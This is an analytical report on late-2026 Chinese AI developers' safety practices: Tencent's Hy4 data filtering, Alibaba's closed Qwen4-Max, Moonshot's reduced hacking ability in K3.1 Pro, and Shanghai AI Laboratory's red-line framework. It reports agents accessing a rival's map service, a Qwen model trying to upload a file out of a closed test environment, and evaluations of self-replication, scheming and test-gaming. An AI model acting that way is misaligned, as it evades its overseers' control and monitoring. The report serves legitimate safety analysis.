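The evaluators' independence depends on terms like those DeepSeek and Concordia disclosed. Their access matters too, since an evaluator without the model's weights cannot measure what a determined user could do with a modified copy. Tencent published the evaluations in its own system card, which gives it more influence over their presentation than DeepSeek had over Concordia's separate report.

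### Agents and self-improvement

Tencent's public statements at launch focused on misuse. In the statement quoted in Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company recognised the risks of "advanced cyber and biological capabilities" and promised to train and release models more responsibly. The quoted statement does not mention loss of control, though Hy4's new abilities make that risk more relevant than it was for Tencent's earlier models.

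One of those abilities is helping to build other models. In its launch statement, Tencent said Hy4 was moving into the next stage of "Recursive Self-Improvement". Hy4 improved the software for training smaller models of the same design, working through Hyra 2.0, a system that runs the model on long research tasks. Tencent's researchers also used Hy4 and Hyra 2.0 to develop a scientific model for data on individual cells and another for physics.

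This is a modest form of self-improvement, since making a training program run faster is ordinary engineering and Hy4 did it for smaller models, not for itself. But Tencent presents the work as a step toward something more ambitious, and TC260 warned in September that self-improving models might eventually develop faster than people can manage. A useful safety test for a model with this job would check whether it takes more computing power than its task allows, changes the tests that grade its work, or interferes with the software that records its actions.

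InternetUA reports that a few weeks earlier, in October, Tencent had also disclosed unexpected behaviour by agents it was using to test other developers' models. While browsing the web, agents linked to Tencent Cloud had looked for information in Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent said the activity did not come from its own Hunyuan models, and that an internal review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter control over agents' internet access and closer monitoring.

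The incident seems minor, but it shows a limit of system cards. A card describes one developer's model, while a large company also runs agents built on other developers' models. Even a perfect evaluation of Hy4 would not have prevented the Amap incident, but restricting what agents may connect to, whatever model they use, might have prevented it.

### Training without lessons in hacking

Tencent's most concrete precaution with Hy4 was to limit what the model learned about hacking. According to Reuters, the company filtered out training material on exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack), reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

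Tencent kept the material it considered defensive, so that Hy4 could still find flaws and help repair them. The launch statement says that this training gave priority to "proof-of-concept" work. A proof of concept is a small demonstration that a flaw is real, such as a file that makes a program crash when someone opens it. A programmer needs one to confirm the problem and check that a repair works, but an attacker can build a working attack from the same crash. Tencent therefore drew its line within a single process, roughly between the skills that CyberGym (finding flaws) and ExploitBench (building attacks) measure.

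Filtering has an important advantage over teaching a model to refuse: if the model never learned a dangerous skill well, a user who strips out its refusals gains much less. GLM-5.3's hacking scores jumped after Zhipu gave it extra practice, which suggests that the choice of training material makes a large difference. Tencent could plausibly limit Hy4's hacking ability by leaving out similar material.

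#### What defenders lose

The excluded subjects are part of everyday defensive work. When a hospital finds an unknown program on its computers, an analyst has no source code and must reverse engineer the program to learn whether it stole patient records. A company with 500 unrepaired flaws needs to know which ones an attacker could exploit so that it can repair those first. Penetration testers attack systems at the owners' request.

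Hy4 may be poor at all of this, and defenders could not fix that by proving good intentions. When a closed model refuses a legitimate request, its developer can give verified security teams a less restricted version, but Tencent would have to train one separately. That may be unnecessary because defenders can use GLM-5.3 instead, although attackers can use it too. As long as another capable open-weight model has the missing skills, Tencent's filter hinders defenders little and prevents little harm. The filter would matter more if most Chinese developers adopted the same limits, or if Hy4's successors overtook competing models in general ability.

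#### Whether users could restore the ability

Users can train Hy4 further to add what Tencent left out. Tencent published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially. TechNode reports that it also supplied resources for fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). Most people will use these to adapt Hy4 to their own business, but someone could also use them to train it on solved hacking exercises.

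Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, was developed without harmful data in its training, but the results were discouraging. Researchers recovered the excluded knowledge by training the model further with very little computing power. Even without this extra training, they could use patterns inside the model to predict how virulent a virus would be about as well as they could with a model trained on unfiltered data. Evo 2 had apparently learned much of the dangerous knowledge from related material that looked harmless.

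Something similar could happen with Hy4. A model that writes complex software has to learn how programs use memory, check passwords and exchange data, and hackers rely on the same knowledge. Attacking a real network differs in that it also requires a long series of decisions, but GLM-5.3 improved at this kind of task through further training.

A user might not need to train Hy4. Its context window can hold several textbooks on exploit development, and an agent with internet access could find them itself. But a model gains less skill from reading textbooks than from thousands of practice attempts, so this would probably restore only part of the ability.

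The main obstacle is the cost of the hardware and skilled engineers needed to fine-tune a model with 770 billion parameters. Most criminals couldn't afford this, but a government or a well-funded gang could. A day earlier, Tencent had also released the weights of a smaller model, Hy4 flash, which is cheaper to retrain, so a good result for the flagship might not hold for Hy4 flash.

To learn how well the filter works, evaluators would have to train Hy4 on attack material and then repeat the cyber tests. The filter would be a strong safeguard if Hy4's scores stayed low after a few weeks of serious effort. If they rose quickly to GLM-5.3's level, Tencent would have shown only that the model is fairly harmless when no one modifies it.

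### The August preview and the November release

Tencent had handled an earlier version of Hy4 differently, releasing a preview and publishing its weights on the same day, 28 August. The preview was the same size as the final model. Caixin's *Tencent Unveils Larger AI Model in Bid to Close Gap With Rivals* (2026) notes that it came less than two months after the previous generation, Hy3, as competition pushed Tencent to release models faster. On the evening of 28 August, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which it had held back for two weeks on safety grounds.

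By November, Tencent had changed the order. It first offered Hy4 as a service, then published the weights and the system card 16 days later. Several events in between may have influenced this change. TC260 published its new safety framework in September, and in October Tencent had its incident with the agents and Moonshot limited the hacking abilities of its own new model. The new order was better because it gave Tencent 16 days to watch how people used Hy4 while it could still fix the model or withhold the weights.

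There is little sign that Tencent seriously considered withholding the weights. It had promised on the first day to publish them soon and was already describing its test results as reassuring. The delay looks more like time to finish the documents than a trial period that might have ended in a decision not to release. Zhipu's slightly shorter delay was more clearly a safety measure, because Zhipu had named a specific danger.

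Tencent could easily improve the procedure by publishing the card before the weights. Outside experts would need at least a few days to read its 81 pages and point out a missing test. Anyone could download Hy4's weights on the day the card appeared, so criticism could affect only the next model.

The preview also weakens the training-data limits, which Reuters and InternetUA describe as a feature of the November model. If Tencent did not apply them to the preview, a hacker can download that August version, which has the same number of parameters and is probably not much less capable. Tencent may also have built the final Hy4 by training the preview further, since ten weeks is a short time to train a model of this size from scratch. In that case, a filter introduced in the autumn would have kept new hacking material out of the training data but would not have removed whatever the model had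 learned by August.

### Was Tencent first with independent evaluations?

Thorbecke's claim that Tencent was first is easier to check than The Paper's claim about ByteDance because it concerns published documents, but whether it is true depends on which documents count.

Outsiders had tested other Chinese developers' models for frontier risks before they tested Tencent's. Concordia AI does such testing through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026, Concordia published a report on the first quarter, which found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia runs the platform independently, so developers do not decide whether their models appear in it. Tencent, by contrast, published outsiders' findings in its own model's system card.

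In August, Zhipu published figures on the software flaws that outside security teams had found using GLM-5.3. This came close to an independent evaluation of frontier risk, but the teams did not assess whether the model was safe to release.

DeepSeek is the closest competitor. Concordia published its assessment of V4 Pro on 25 November, five days after Tencent's card. DeepSeek may well have commissioned its evaluation before Tencent's was finished, since tests in five risk areas take weeks to design and run. But Tencent published first, and it released its evaluation with the weights of a new model, whereas V4 Pro had been available since August.

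The claim also covers only companies, which excludes Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. With that restriction, Thorbecke is probably right. The achievement is narrow, and a five-day lead is better evidence of how quickly Chinese developers were changing their habits in November 2026 than of a lasting difference between Tencent and DeepSeek.

### Who does the safety work

Tencent appears not to have announced a named unit for frontier risk, so the card does not disprove The Paper's claim that ByteDance was first to set up a separate department. The 81-page card clearly took a good deal of safety work, but it could have come from a permanent team or from people borrowed from several departments for a few months. Tencent signed the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024, in which it promised to set up a safety team or structure and name a leader. The coverage of Hy4 does not identify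 that leader or the person who approved the card.

InternetUA attributes the in-house tests to the company's *bezpeka* specialists. Like *anquan*, the Ukrainian word can mean either safety or security, so these could be AI safety researchers or people who normally protect Tencent's networks. The second reading is plausible because Tencent has long been strong in network security. Its Keen Security Lab became known in 2016 for taking remote control of a Tesla. Xuanwu Lab studies flaws in software and devices, and Zhuque Lab works on the security of AI systems.

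Researchers at these laboratories would be well qualified to judge whether Hy4 can carry out a cyberattack. Xuanwu Lab had already helped Zhipu use its GLM models to look for software flaws, so Tencent staff had seen what a model with strong hacking skills could do before Tencent limited those skills in Hy4. However, the specialists who tested Hy4 may not have come from any of the three laboratories, and they may have had no say over the release. Experience of breaking into cars and phones also does not prepare someone to assess biological risk, or to notice when a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test.

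Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, is the most visible person on the subject. As Hy4 came out, Yao warned that AI would soon reach a critical threshold in biology, speeding up drug discovery but also raising the risk of bioweapons and new pandemics, according to BigGo Finance. Chief scientists rarely talk so openly about the danger during a product launch. Yao also has a strong interest in improving the models. On 21 November, the day after the weights came out, Yao and the Hunyuan team answered questions on Reddit for two hours. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that the team saw considerable room for improvement in Hy4, especially in post-training, and was investing heavily in reinforcement learning and planning a much larger successor.

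If Yao is right about biology, that successor may come much closer to the high-risk threshold than Hy4 did. Tencent would then have to decide whether to publish the weights of a model it had found dangerous in its own tests. The accounts of Hy4's release mention no rule that would require Tencent to keep such weights private.

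## Alibaba and Moonshot: limiting what is released

In the weeks around Tencent's launch of Hy4, two other developers limited what they released. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company in Hangzhou, kept its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, on its own servers. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3.1 Pro with open weights after removing some of the data that had taught the model to exploit software flaws.

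### Qwen4-Max and its guardrails

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, after a limited preview that began five days earlier. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and reads text, images and video. Alibaba kept the model's weights private and promised to release smaller versions soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Thorbecke credits Alibaba with new guardrails for its flagship and with keeping "the more powerful version closed"; the flagship and the closed version are the same model, Qwen4-Max.

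The guardrails Alibaba announced change the model itself, though the term often refers to filters that run around a model. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company removed training data aimed at improving attack skills and kept data for defensive work, such as finding and repairing software flaws. Alibaba also added safety training to reduce CBRN risks. Like Tencent's filter, the data removal limits what the model can do for any user, whereas safety training usually leaves the knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak may still reach it.

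News reports describe the aim of the data removal differently. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026), from the Spanish agency EFE, says the aim was to limit cyberattacks. Jornal Económico's *Alibaba lança novo modelo de inteligência artificial com reforço da cibersegurança* (2026), which draws on the Portuguese agency Lusa, says Alibaba filtered the data to eliminate offensive abilities. The second claim is much stronger, and Moonshot's results with a similar method make it hard to believe without a test.

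Coverage of the launch includes coding scores and the costs of office tasks, but no safety scores. To support its claims, Alibaba would need to test Qwen4-Max and a version trained on the full data on the same hacking tasks, and have specialists try to get dangerous biological advice from Qwen4-Max.

Neither measure addresses the behavior that the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in October. Cohere said that the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment. Limits on an agent's internet connections would help more, as they might have in Tencent's Amap incident.

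Alibaba has a filter, Qwen3Guard, that could add another layer of protection. The Qwen team released it in September 2025 as a set of small open-weight models that sort requests and answers into safe, controversial and unsafe. One version checks each token as the main model writes it, so the service can stop an unsafe answer partway through. It is unclear whether Alibaba runs Qwen4-Max behind this filter.

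### Why Alibaba kept the weights

Alibaba may have kept Qwen4-Max closed for safety reasons, since it announced its limits on cyberattacks and CBRN risks at the same time, but none of the coverage quotes it as saying so. The model's abilities also don't obviously call for special caution. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, counts 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement, and Qwen4-Max came first on four of them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on practical computer tasks, it scored 48.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

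The history of the Qwen series favours a commercial explanation. According to PyTorchKR, the previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, which came out only in August 2026, was the first "Max" model whose weights Alibaba had published. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed was therefore a return to the company's usual practice with its largest models. In July, before either model launched, a ChinaTalk analyst observed that Chinese developers were already closing models to make money.

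Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max through its cloud service for $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and includes it in its own apps. If the weights were public, other cloud companies could run it and undercut those prices. The risk may be greater than with the previous model because Qwen4-Max is cheaper to run. It uses 71 billion parameters per token, down from 95 billion, and the average cost of a task on Alibaba's internal test of office work fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

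Another commercial motive might be to keep the design secret. Alibaba rebuilt three parts of the model's architecture but described them only in outline, and anyone with the weights and the code to run them could study the details. However, Alibaba has promised smaller open models from the same family, which may reveal much of the design. Its cloud business also gives it a reason to publish weights, since developers who start with a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's computers to run it.

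The evidence for regulation is weaker. Reuters had reported in July that officials were considering limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models, and Alibaba may have closed Qwen4-Max in anticipation. But Moonshot and Tencent published the weights of comparable models that same month, so there was evidently no general ban. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast discussion from July, Aqib Zakaria interpreted President Xi's praise of open source as a signal that Beijing would prefer developers not to close their models. Irene Zhang thought that Xi was complimenting open source and leaving the choice to companies. Neither reading suggests that officials were pushing Alibaba towards a closed release, though they could have asked privately.

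Revenue is therefore the best-supported explanation. This matters for judging Alibaba's safety practices because a company that closes a model to protect sales may open the next one when its commercial interests change, as Alibaba did in August.

### Alibaba's safety researchers

Alibaba had a laboratory for AI safety and governance well before October 2026, and its researchers publish as Alibaba AAIG. In September 2025 they released Oyster-I, a language model trained to do more than refuse when a conversation becomes risky. For example, a distressed person who asks about ways to hurt themselves may turn to a worse source of advice if a model only refuses. Oyster-I is supposed to withhold the dangerous information and steer the person towards help.

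The laboratory also studied deliberate attacks by building Strata-Sword, a set of jailbreaks graded by how much reasoning a model needs to understand them. A simple attack might ask for something harmful directly, while a harder one might hide the request in a puzzle the model must solve first. This work is alignment research as ByteDance uses the term, though it concerns harmful answers more than CBRN weapons or loss of control.

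AAIG appears to be separate from the team that builds Qwen, Alibaba's flagship model family. Qwen3Guard came out in the same month as Oyster-I but under the Qwen team's name, so Alibaba had people working on safety both inside and outside that team. AAIG is strong evidence against the broad version of The Paper's claim, that no large Chinese AI developer had a separate safety unit before ByteDance. It is weaker evidence against the narrow version, because Seed's department sits inside the lab that builds ByteDance's models.

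AAIG's role in releases is also unclear. Alibaba promised to appoint an AI safety leader when it signed the Chinese industry pledge in December 2024, but that person need not work at AAIG. The accounts of Qwen4-Max do not identify who chose the data to remove, whom they report to, or who could have delayed the launch. The Qwen team may have done all the safety work itself.

Staff departures could also affect this work, because a safety group elsewhere in the company would find it harder to influence a training team whose members keep changing. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk said in July that everyone good at Qwen had quit. This was surely an exaggeration, since the team released two flagship models in the next four months.

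### How Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability

Moonshot provides much better evidence about its own measure. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and said that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Moonshot did this by changing the model's training rather than by putting a filter around the finished model.

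Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 that used far more computing power in post-training. Much of that post-training was reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields at once. The model's ability to find and exploit flaws grew as the training increased.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general data for mid-training and to a group of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training comes between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its final training as an assistant. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

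Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. This is a little generous, since its reinforcement learning included security tasks, even if they were meant to teach defence. Zhipu similarly called GLM-5.3's hacking ability "emergent" after giving the model practice at finding flaws.

To measure the effect, Moonshot used an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system used on most servers) and Node.js (a popular tool for running web services). The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and must build an attack that makes the program run code of the attacker's choice with the usual defences switched on.

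| Version of K3.1 Pro | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Trained without it, for release | 81.0% |

The comparison is valuable because Tencent and Alibaba, which also filtered their data, are not known to have published one like it. But the reduction was small. The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the version for release still solved 81% of the tasks and, according to Maier, remained considerably better at them than K3. Moonshot slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability but did not return it to July's level.

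The three attempts make the scores look high, and may also hide part of the effect. Suppose for illustration that every task is equally hard and that the attempts are independent. If the chance of success in one attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in three is:

1 − (1 − *p*)³

The published scores would then correspond to a success rate per attempt of about 54% with the security data and 43% without it. This gap is slightly larger than the one between the published scores, but it would almost disappear with repeated attempts, since both versions would succeed more than 99% of the time within ten attempts. These figures are only a guide, because real tasks vary in difficulty and a model may never solve some of them. Still, they show why a modest drop in ability offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

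General coding practice probably accounts for much of what remained, since it teaches many of the same skills. K3's original training may also have contributed, because Moonshot removed data only from later stages.

### Whether the ability could come back

Moonshot does not appear to have published a test of training K3.1 Pro further to restore its hacking ability. In Moonshot's own comparison, the version that kept the security data reached 90.5%, which is a rough guide to what a skilled team with the weights and a similar collection of tasks could reasonably aim for. GLM-5.3 had already shown how quickly further training can improve a model's hacking.

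In July, the British and American government testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. They published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was much weaker at exploiting security flaws than one would expect from its strong general scores.

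The Decoder offers a possible reason, based on a disputed accusation by Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of attacks. If this explanation is right, K3 accidentally received the kind of restricted training that Moonshot later chose for K3.1 Pro. The restriction didn't last, because three months of further training sharply raised the model's hacking ability. Alternatively, K3 may have had less practice at security tasks.

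As with Hy4, cost would stop most people from retraining K3.1 Pro. In the *Kimi and Xi* discussion, Zakaria estimated that running K3 takes about a dozen AI chips and a couple of million dollars. K3.1 Pro is about the same size, and training it would cost more than running it. But an attacker who can afford to run the model has little reason to retrain it, because the released version already solves 81% of the tasks. Whether retraining can restore the ability would matter more if Moonshot had removed most of it.

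### Moonshot's reasons for releasing the weights

Moonshot does not want its open weights to advance the state of the art in hacking. According to Maier, it defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open models help defenders, such as a team checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

This principle resembles the policy DeepSeek published six weeks later, and has a similar weakness. A closed model may be better at building attacks, but its developer can block abusive customers. Nobody can block someone who has downloaded K3.1 Pro, so the release can give a criminal new practical help even if a stronger model already exists. Outsiders also can't check the comparison, because it depends on Moonshot's internal test.

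Moonshot has particular reason to worry about downloaded copies. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, in the government institutes' tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Limiting what a model can do matters more if it doesn't reliably refuse.

Moonshot runs a filter on its own service, at least for K3. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model on Moonshot's service with the filter active and on another company's servers without it. Comparing the two is a sensible way to find out how much protection a downloaded copy loses, but Agarwal switched K3's reasoning on only in the filtered test, so any difference between the results can't be attributed to the filter alone.

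Moonshot promised K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, 11 days after the launch. The interval was the same for K3, so the timing looks routine. Moonshot took its precaution during training, and there is no sign that it used the 11 days for further safety checks.

### Who does the work at Moonshot

Little is publicly known about Moonshot's safety staff, including how many there are, who leads them and whom they report to. The training team must have been involved in some of the work, because a security office alone could not have removed data from two stages of training or produced a second version of the model for comparison. Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek publicly promised to have safety teams by signing the Chinese industry pledge. Moonshot was not among the first signatories, so it had not made that promise, though it may still have a safety team.

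In *Kimi and Xi*, Lily Ottinger described meeting AI researchers in China who expected to make models "exactly as safe as is required by law" because they were short of computing power. Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro. It tested the model's hacking ability, spent computing power on a comparison, and published a result that was only moderately flattering, none of which Chinese law required.

Moonshot's principle about staying behind older closed models is also the closest thing it has to a release rule. If a future Kimi model became the best in the world at hacking, the company would have to weaken it, delay its release or violate the principle. But Moonshot has not named anyone with the authority to enforce the principle. The principle also covers only cyberattacks, so a model could comply and still give dangerous help with a pathogen.

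### A closed model and a weakened open one

Alibaba can keep correcting Qwen4-Max. If a tester finds a way to extract instructions for a nerve agent, the company can retrain the model, add a filter or suspend the service, and every user will get the change at once. A ChinaTalk analyst similarly noted that a developer or the government can withdraw any closed model that proves too dangerous. Withdrawal can't undo an attack, and it works only if Alibaba notices the problem and is willing to lose the sales.

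Other developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training on its answers. If Kratsios was right about K3, Moonshot copied much of Fable's skill without having its weights. The Decoder's explanation for K3's weak hacking scores suggests that filters can limit such copying, since rivals can't train on answers the model doesn't give. Filters on Qwen4-Max could therefore affect other developers' models as well as Alibaba's users.

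Moonshot can't correct downloaded copies of K3.1 Pro. The licence for K3 protected Moonshot's income but offered little protection against misuse. According to TechInformed, large companies needed an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to the model, but internal use did not require one.

Outsiders have used access to the weights of open Qwen models both to remove restrictions and to try to repair faults. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the anoni.net community, reports that the company Interpretic AI measured how often Qwen3.8-27B censored its answers to political questions in Chinese. On 31 October, Interpretic AI released a version with the censorship removed. Another company, Hirundo, found that the security of code from Qwen3-Coder varied with the client named in its instructions, and published its own modified version.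 No one had independently replicated either result by 1 November, and both companies have an interest in finding faults because they publish altered models.

Open weights also make a developer's safety claims easier to check. Any well-equipped lab can retrain K3.1 Pro on security tasks and measure how quickly its score rises. It can only send requests to Qwen4-Max, so it must trust Alibaba's account of what the company removed.

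Alibaba will face Moonshot's problem when it publishes the smaller Qwen4 models. According to PyTorchKR, these models will use training methods from the same generation as Qwen4-Max, though Alibaba has not announced their sizes or release dates. If Alibaba releases them without removing the attack data from their training, its strictest limits will have gone to Qwen4-Max, the only one of these models it can still correct after release.

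## Shanghai AI Laboratory: a risk framework from a state-backed lab

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that trains AI models and tests other developers' models for severe risks. It had an AI safety unit at least 18 months before ByteDance announced its department. If the laboratory counts as a frontier lab, The Paper's claim about ByteDance is probably wrong.

The laboratory debuted at the World AI Conference in July 2020 as a "national-level new-type research institute", according to China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*. MERICS, a German think tank on China, describes its resources and infrastructure as excellent in *Profile*. The laboratory does not appear to publish its budget, so it is unclear how much of its money comes from central government, the city of Shanghai or companies.

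Zhou Bowen, who previously worked at IBM and the online retailer JD.com, became head of Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2024. Zhou wants to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but has also called for strong safeguards. In the first speech after taking over, Zhou urged AI developers to shift investment towards safety.

### Whether it is a frontier lab

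The laboratory trains general-purpose models, including the InternLM language models and the InternVL series. According to labindex, an online directory that gives no sources, these models consistently lead open-source benchmarks.

Other evaluators' choices suggest that the laboratory's models are no longer near the frontier. Concordia AI chose Zhipu's and Moonshot's models as the Chinese comparisons for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The Chinese models in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) come from Alibaba, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. The laboratory also left its own models out of its two reports on frontier risks, though it may have done so to avoid grading itself.

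The laboratory is therefore probably not a frontier lab in late 2026, if the term requires models close to the most capable available. It had a stronger claim to the term two years earlier, when MERICS described state-backed labs like it as frontrunners in advanced AI development. If it was at the frontier when it set up its safety unit, it was a frontier lab with such a unit before ByteDance was, even if its models later fell behind.

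### The AI Safety Center

By April 2025, Shanghai AI Lab had an AI Safety Center, which it describes as a non-profit research organisation that links universities, industry and governments. The centre's staff work on safety throughout the life of an AI system, from choosing a use and preparing the data to training the model and delivering the product. They also study how AI agents affect society and advise on policy.

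The centre also aims to align a model's values, not just its behaviour, with human values. A model can learn to refuse a list of dangerous questions without learning why they are dangerous, and may then answer a similar question that is not on the list. This aim is close to what ByteDance means by alignment.

It is unclear when the centre opened or who runs it. In April 2025, SCAI's *Chaochao LU* (2025), a Singapore government page, listed Lu Chaochao as the laboratory's "Lead of Safe AI", which may mean head of the centre. By January 2026, Teng, a researcher at the laboratory, was calling the unit the Safe & Trustworthy Center. The laboratory may have renamed the centre or set up a second one.

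The laboratory had a named safety unit before October 2026, inside an organisation that trains its own models. The unit is therefore a closer match for Seed's department than Alibaba's AAIG, which appears to be separate from the Qwen team. The centre's reporting line is not public, but Zhou and Lu both co-wrote the laboratory's latest risk report, so the laboratory's head is evidently paying attention to the work.

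### Yellow lines, red lines and zones

In 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a method for deciding how dangerous a model is and what to do about it. The laboratory explained and applied the method that July in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

Evaluators begin by breaking a possible disaster into three parts: the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability that makes the harm possible. In an attack on a city's water supply, the environment might be a service that lets an agent run code and use the internet, the source might be a criminal with little training, and the ability would be skill at breaking into industrial control systems. A developer can reduce the risk by changing any of the three, for example by cutting off the agent's internet access.

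This analysis produces two kinds of limit. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line marks a specific threat scenario that could lead to such an outcome, and serves as an early warning. The two lines divide models into three zones.

| Zone | Position | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the yellow and red lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
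| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough |

The framework's response to the red zone is a promise to stop, which Chinese companies left out of their industry pledge. Like the pledge, the framework is voluntary.

The responses fit closed models better than open-weight ones, because a developer cannot monitor or control downloaded copies. A developer that applied the yellow zone strictly would therefore have to keep a model's weights private, at least until it had reduced the risk in the model itself.

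### The AI-45° Law

The framework's authors took their general approach from the "AI-45° Law", which researchers proposed in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). They imagined a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Ideally, a developer improves both at the same rate, so its models move along a line at 45 degrees:

change in safety = change in capability

The researchers allow some deviation from the line but believe that safety has fallen far behind capability. They place the red lines in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. Their examples are an AI copying or improving itself without human help, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and deceiving people. These examples come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose statement Zhipu's chief executive signed.

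The law is a recommendation about how to develop AI rather than a pattern that researchers have observed. It is hard to apply literally because safety and capability have no common unit. A model might gain ten points on a coding test and ten on a test of refusing dangerous requests, but those gains are not necessarily equal, and rescaling either axis changes the angle of the line. Equal progress is also not always enough, because a model that starts well below the line will stay there if both scores rise at the same rate.

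The laboratory tried the idea on its own model, described in *SafeWork-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with a model that had strong general abilities and trained it by reinforcement learning in two stages, first to improve those abilities and then to improve safety and capability together. During training, several verifiers scored the model's answers by different standards. For example, one might check whether an answer about chemistry is correct, and another whether it is safe to give.

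The researchers concluded that safety and capability can improve together, although many people see them as conflicting goals. They also found that shorter, more efficient reasoning improved safety. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single training method and does not show that safety would keep pace with capability in a much more capable model.

### Results for 18 models in July 2025

For its first report, the laboratory tested 18 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in seven risk areas and found that none crossed a red line.

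| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most possibly yellow |
| Collusion between agents | No zone |

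In uncontrolled AI research and development, a model appears to follow its developers' goal during their research while secretly pursuing a different one. Collusion received no zone because it depends on how several agents act together and can't be assessed from one model's ability alone.

The biological and chemical result is less certain than the others. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, and thought a firmer conclusion would require more detailed study. A cautious developer would treat such a model as having crossed the line until someone completed that study.

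Persuasion alone put most of the models in the zone where controlled deployment is recommended. But 13 of the 18 were open-weight models that anyone could already download, so it was too late to control the deployment of many of them.

In the laboratory's self-replication tests, an agent must copy its weights, its program and the software it needs onto another machine, and get the copy working without human help. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported in September 2025 that the laboratory had highlighted DeepSeek's V3 and R1 when it warned that AI might copy itself without oversight. The warning fits R1 better, because only reasoning models reached the laboratory's yellow zone and it classed V3 as a standard model.

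The laboratory also found that newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. This trend is contrary to the AI-45° Law, since safety in these areas fell as capability rose.

### From a hacking test to a zone

Cyberattacks are an example of how evaluators use a test result to assign a zone. Evaluators consider two threats: a model that helps a human attacker do more than the person could alone, and a model that carries out the whole attack itself.

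The laboratory tests for the first threat with capture-the-flag challenges. Using ordinary hacking tools in a closed test environment, the agent must break into a server and find a piece of text called the flag. Each flag earns points, and the score measures separate skills such as attacking websites, breaking codes and reverse engineering. The test for the second threat uses a more realistic setting that can include defences. There, the agent must carry out every stage of an attack, from studying the target to reaching its final objective.

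Next, the evaluators compare the results with the yellow line. The line describes a threat scenario, so someone has to judge whether the results show that the model could make it happen. In July 2025, the laboratory judged that none of the 18 models had crossed the line in either test. This put them all in the green zone for cyberattacks, where the framework allowed routine deployment with continuous monitoring.

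In the next edition of the report, published under the same title, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult challenges but still consistently failed those that required long plans or complex reverse engineering. When a first attempt failed, the models typically did not correct the error or try another approach.

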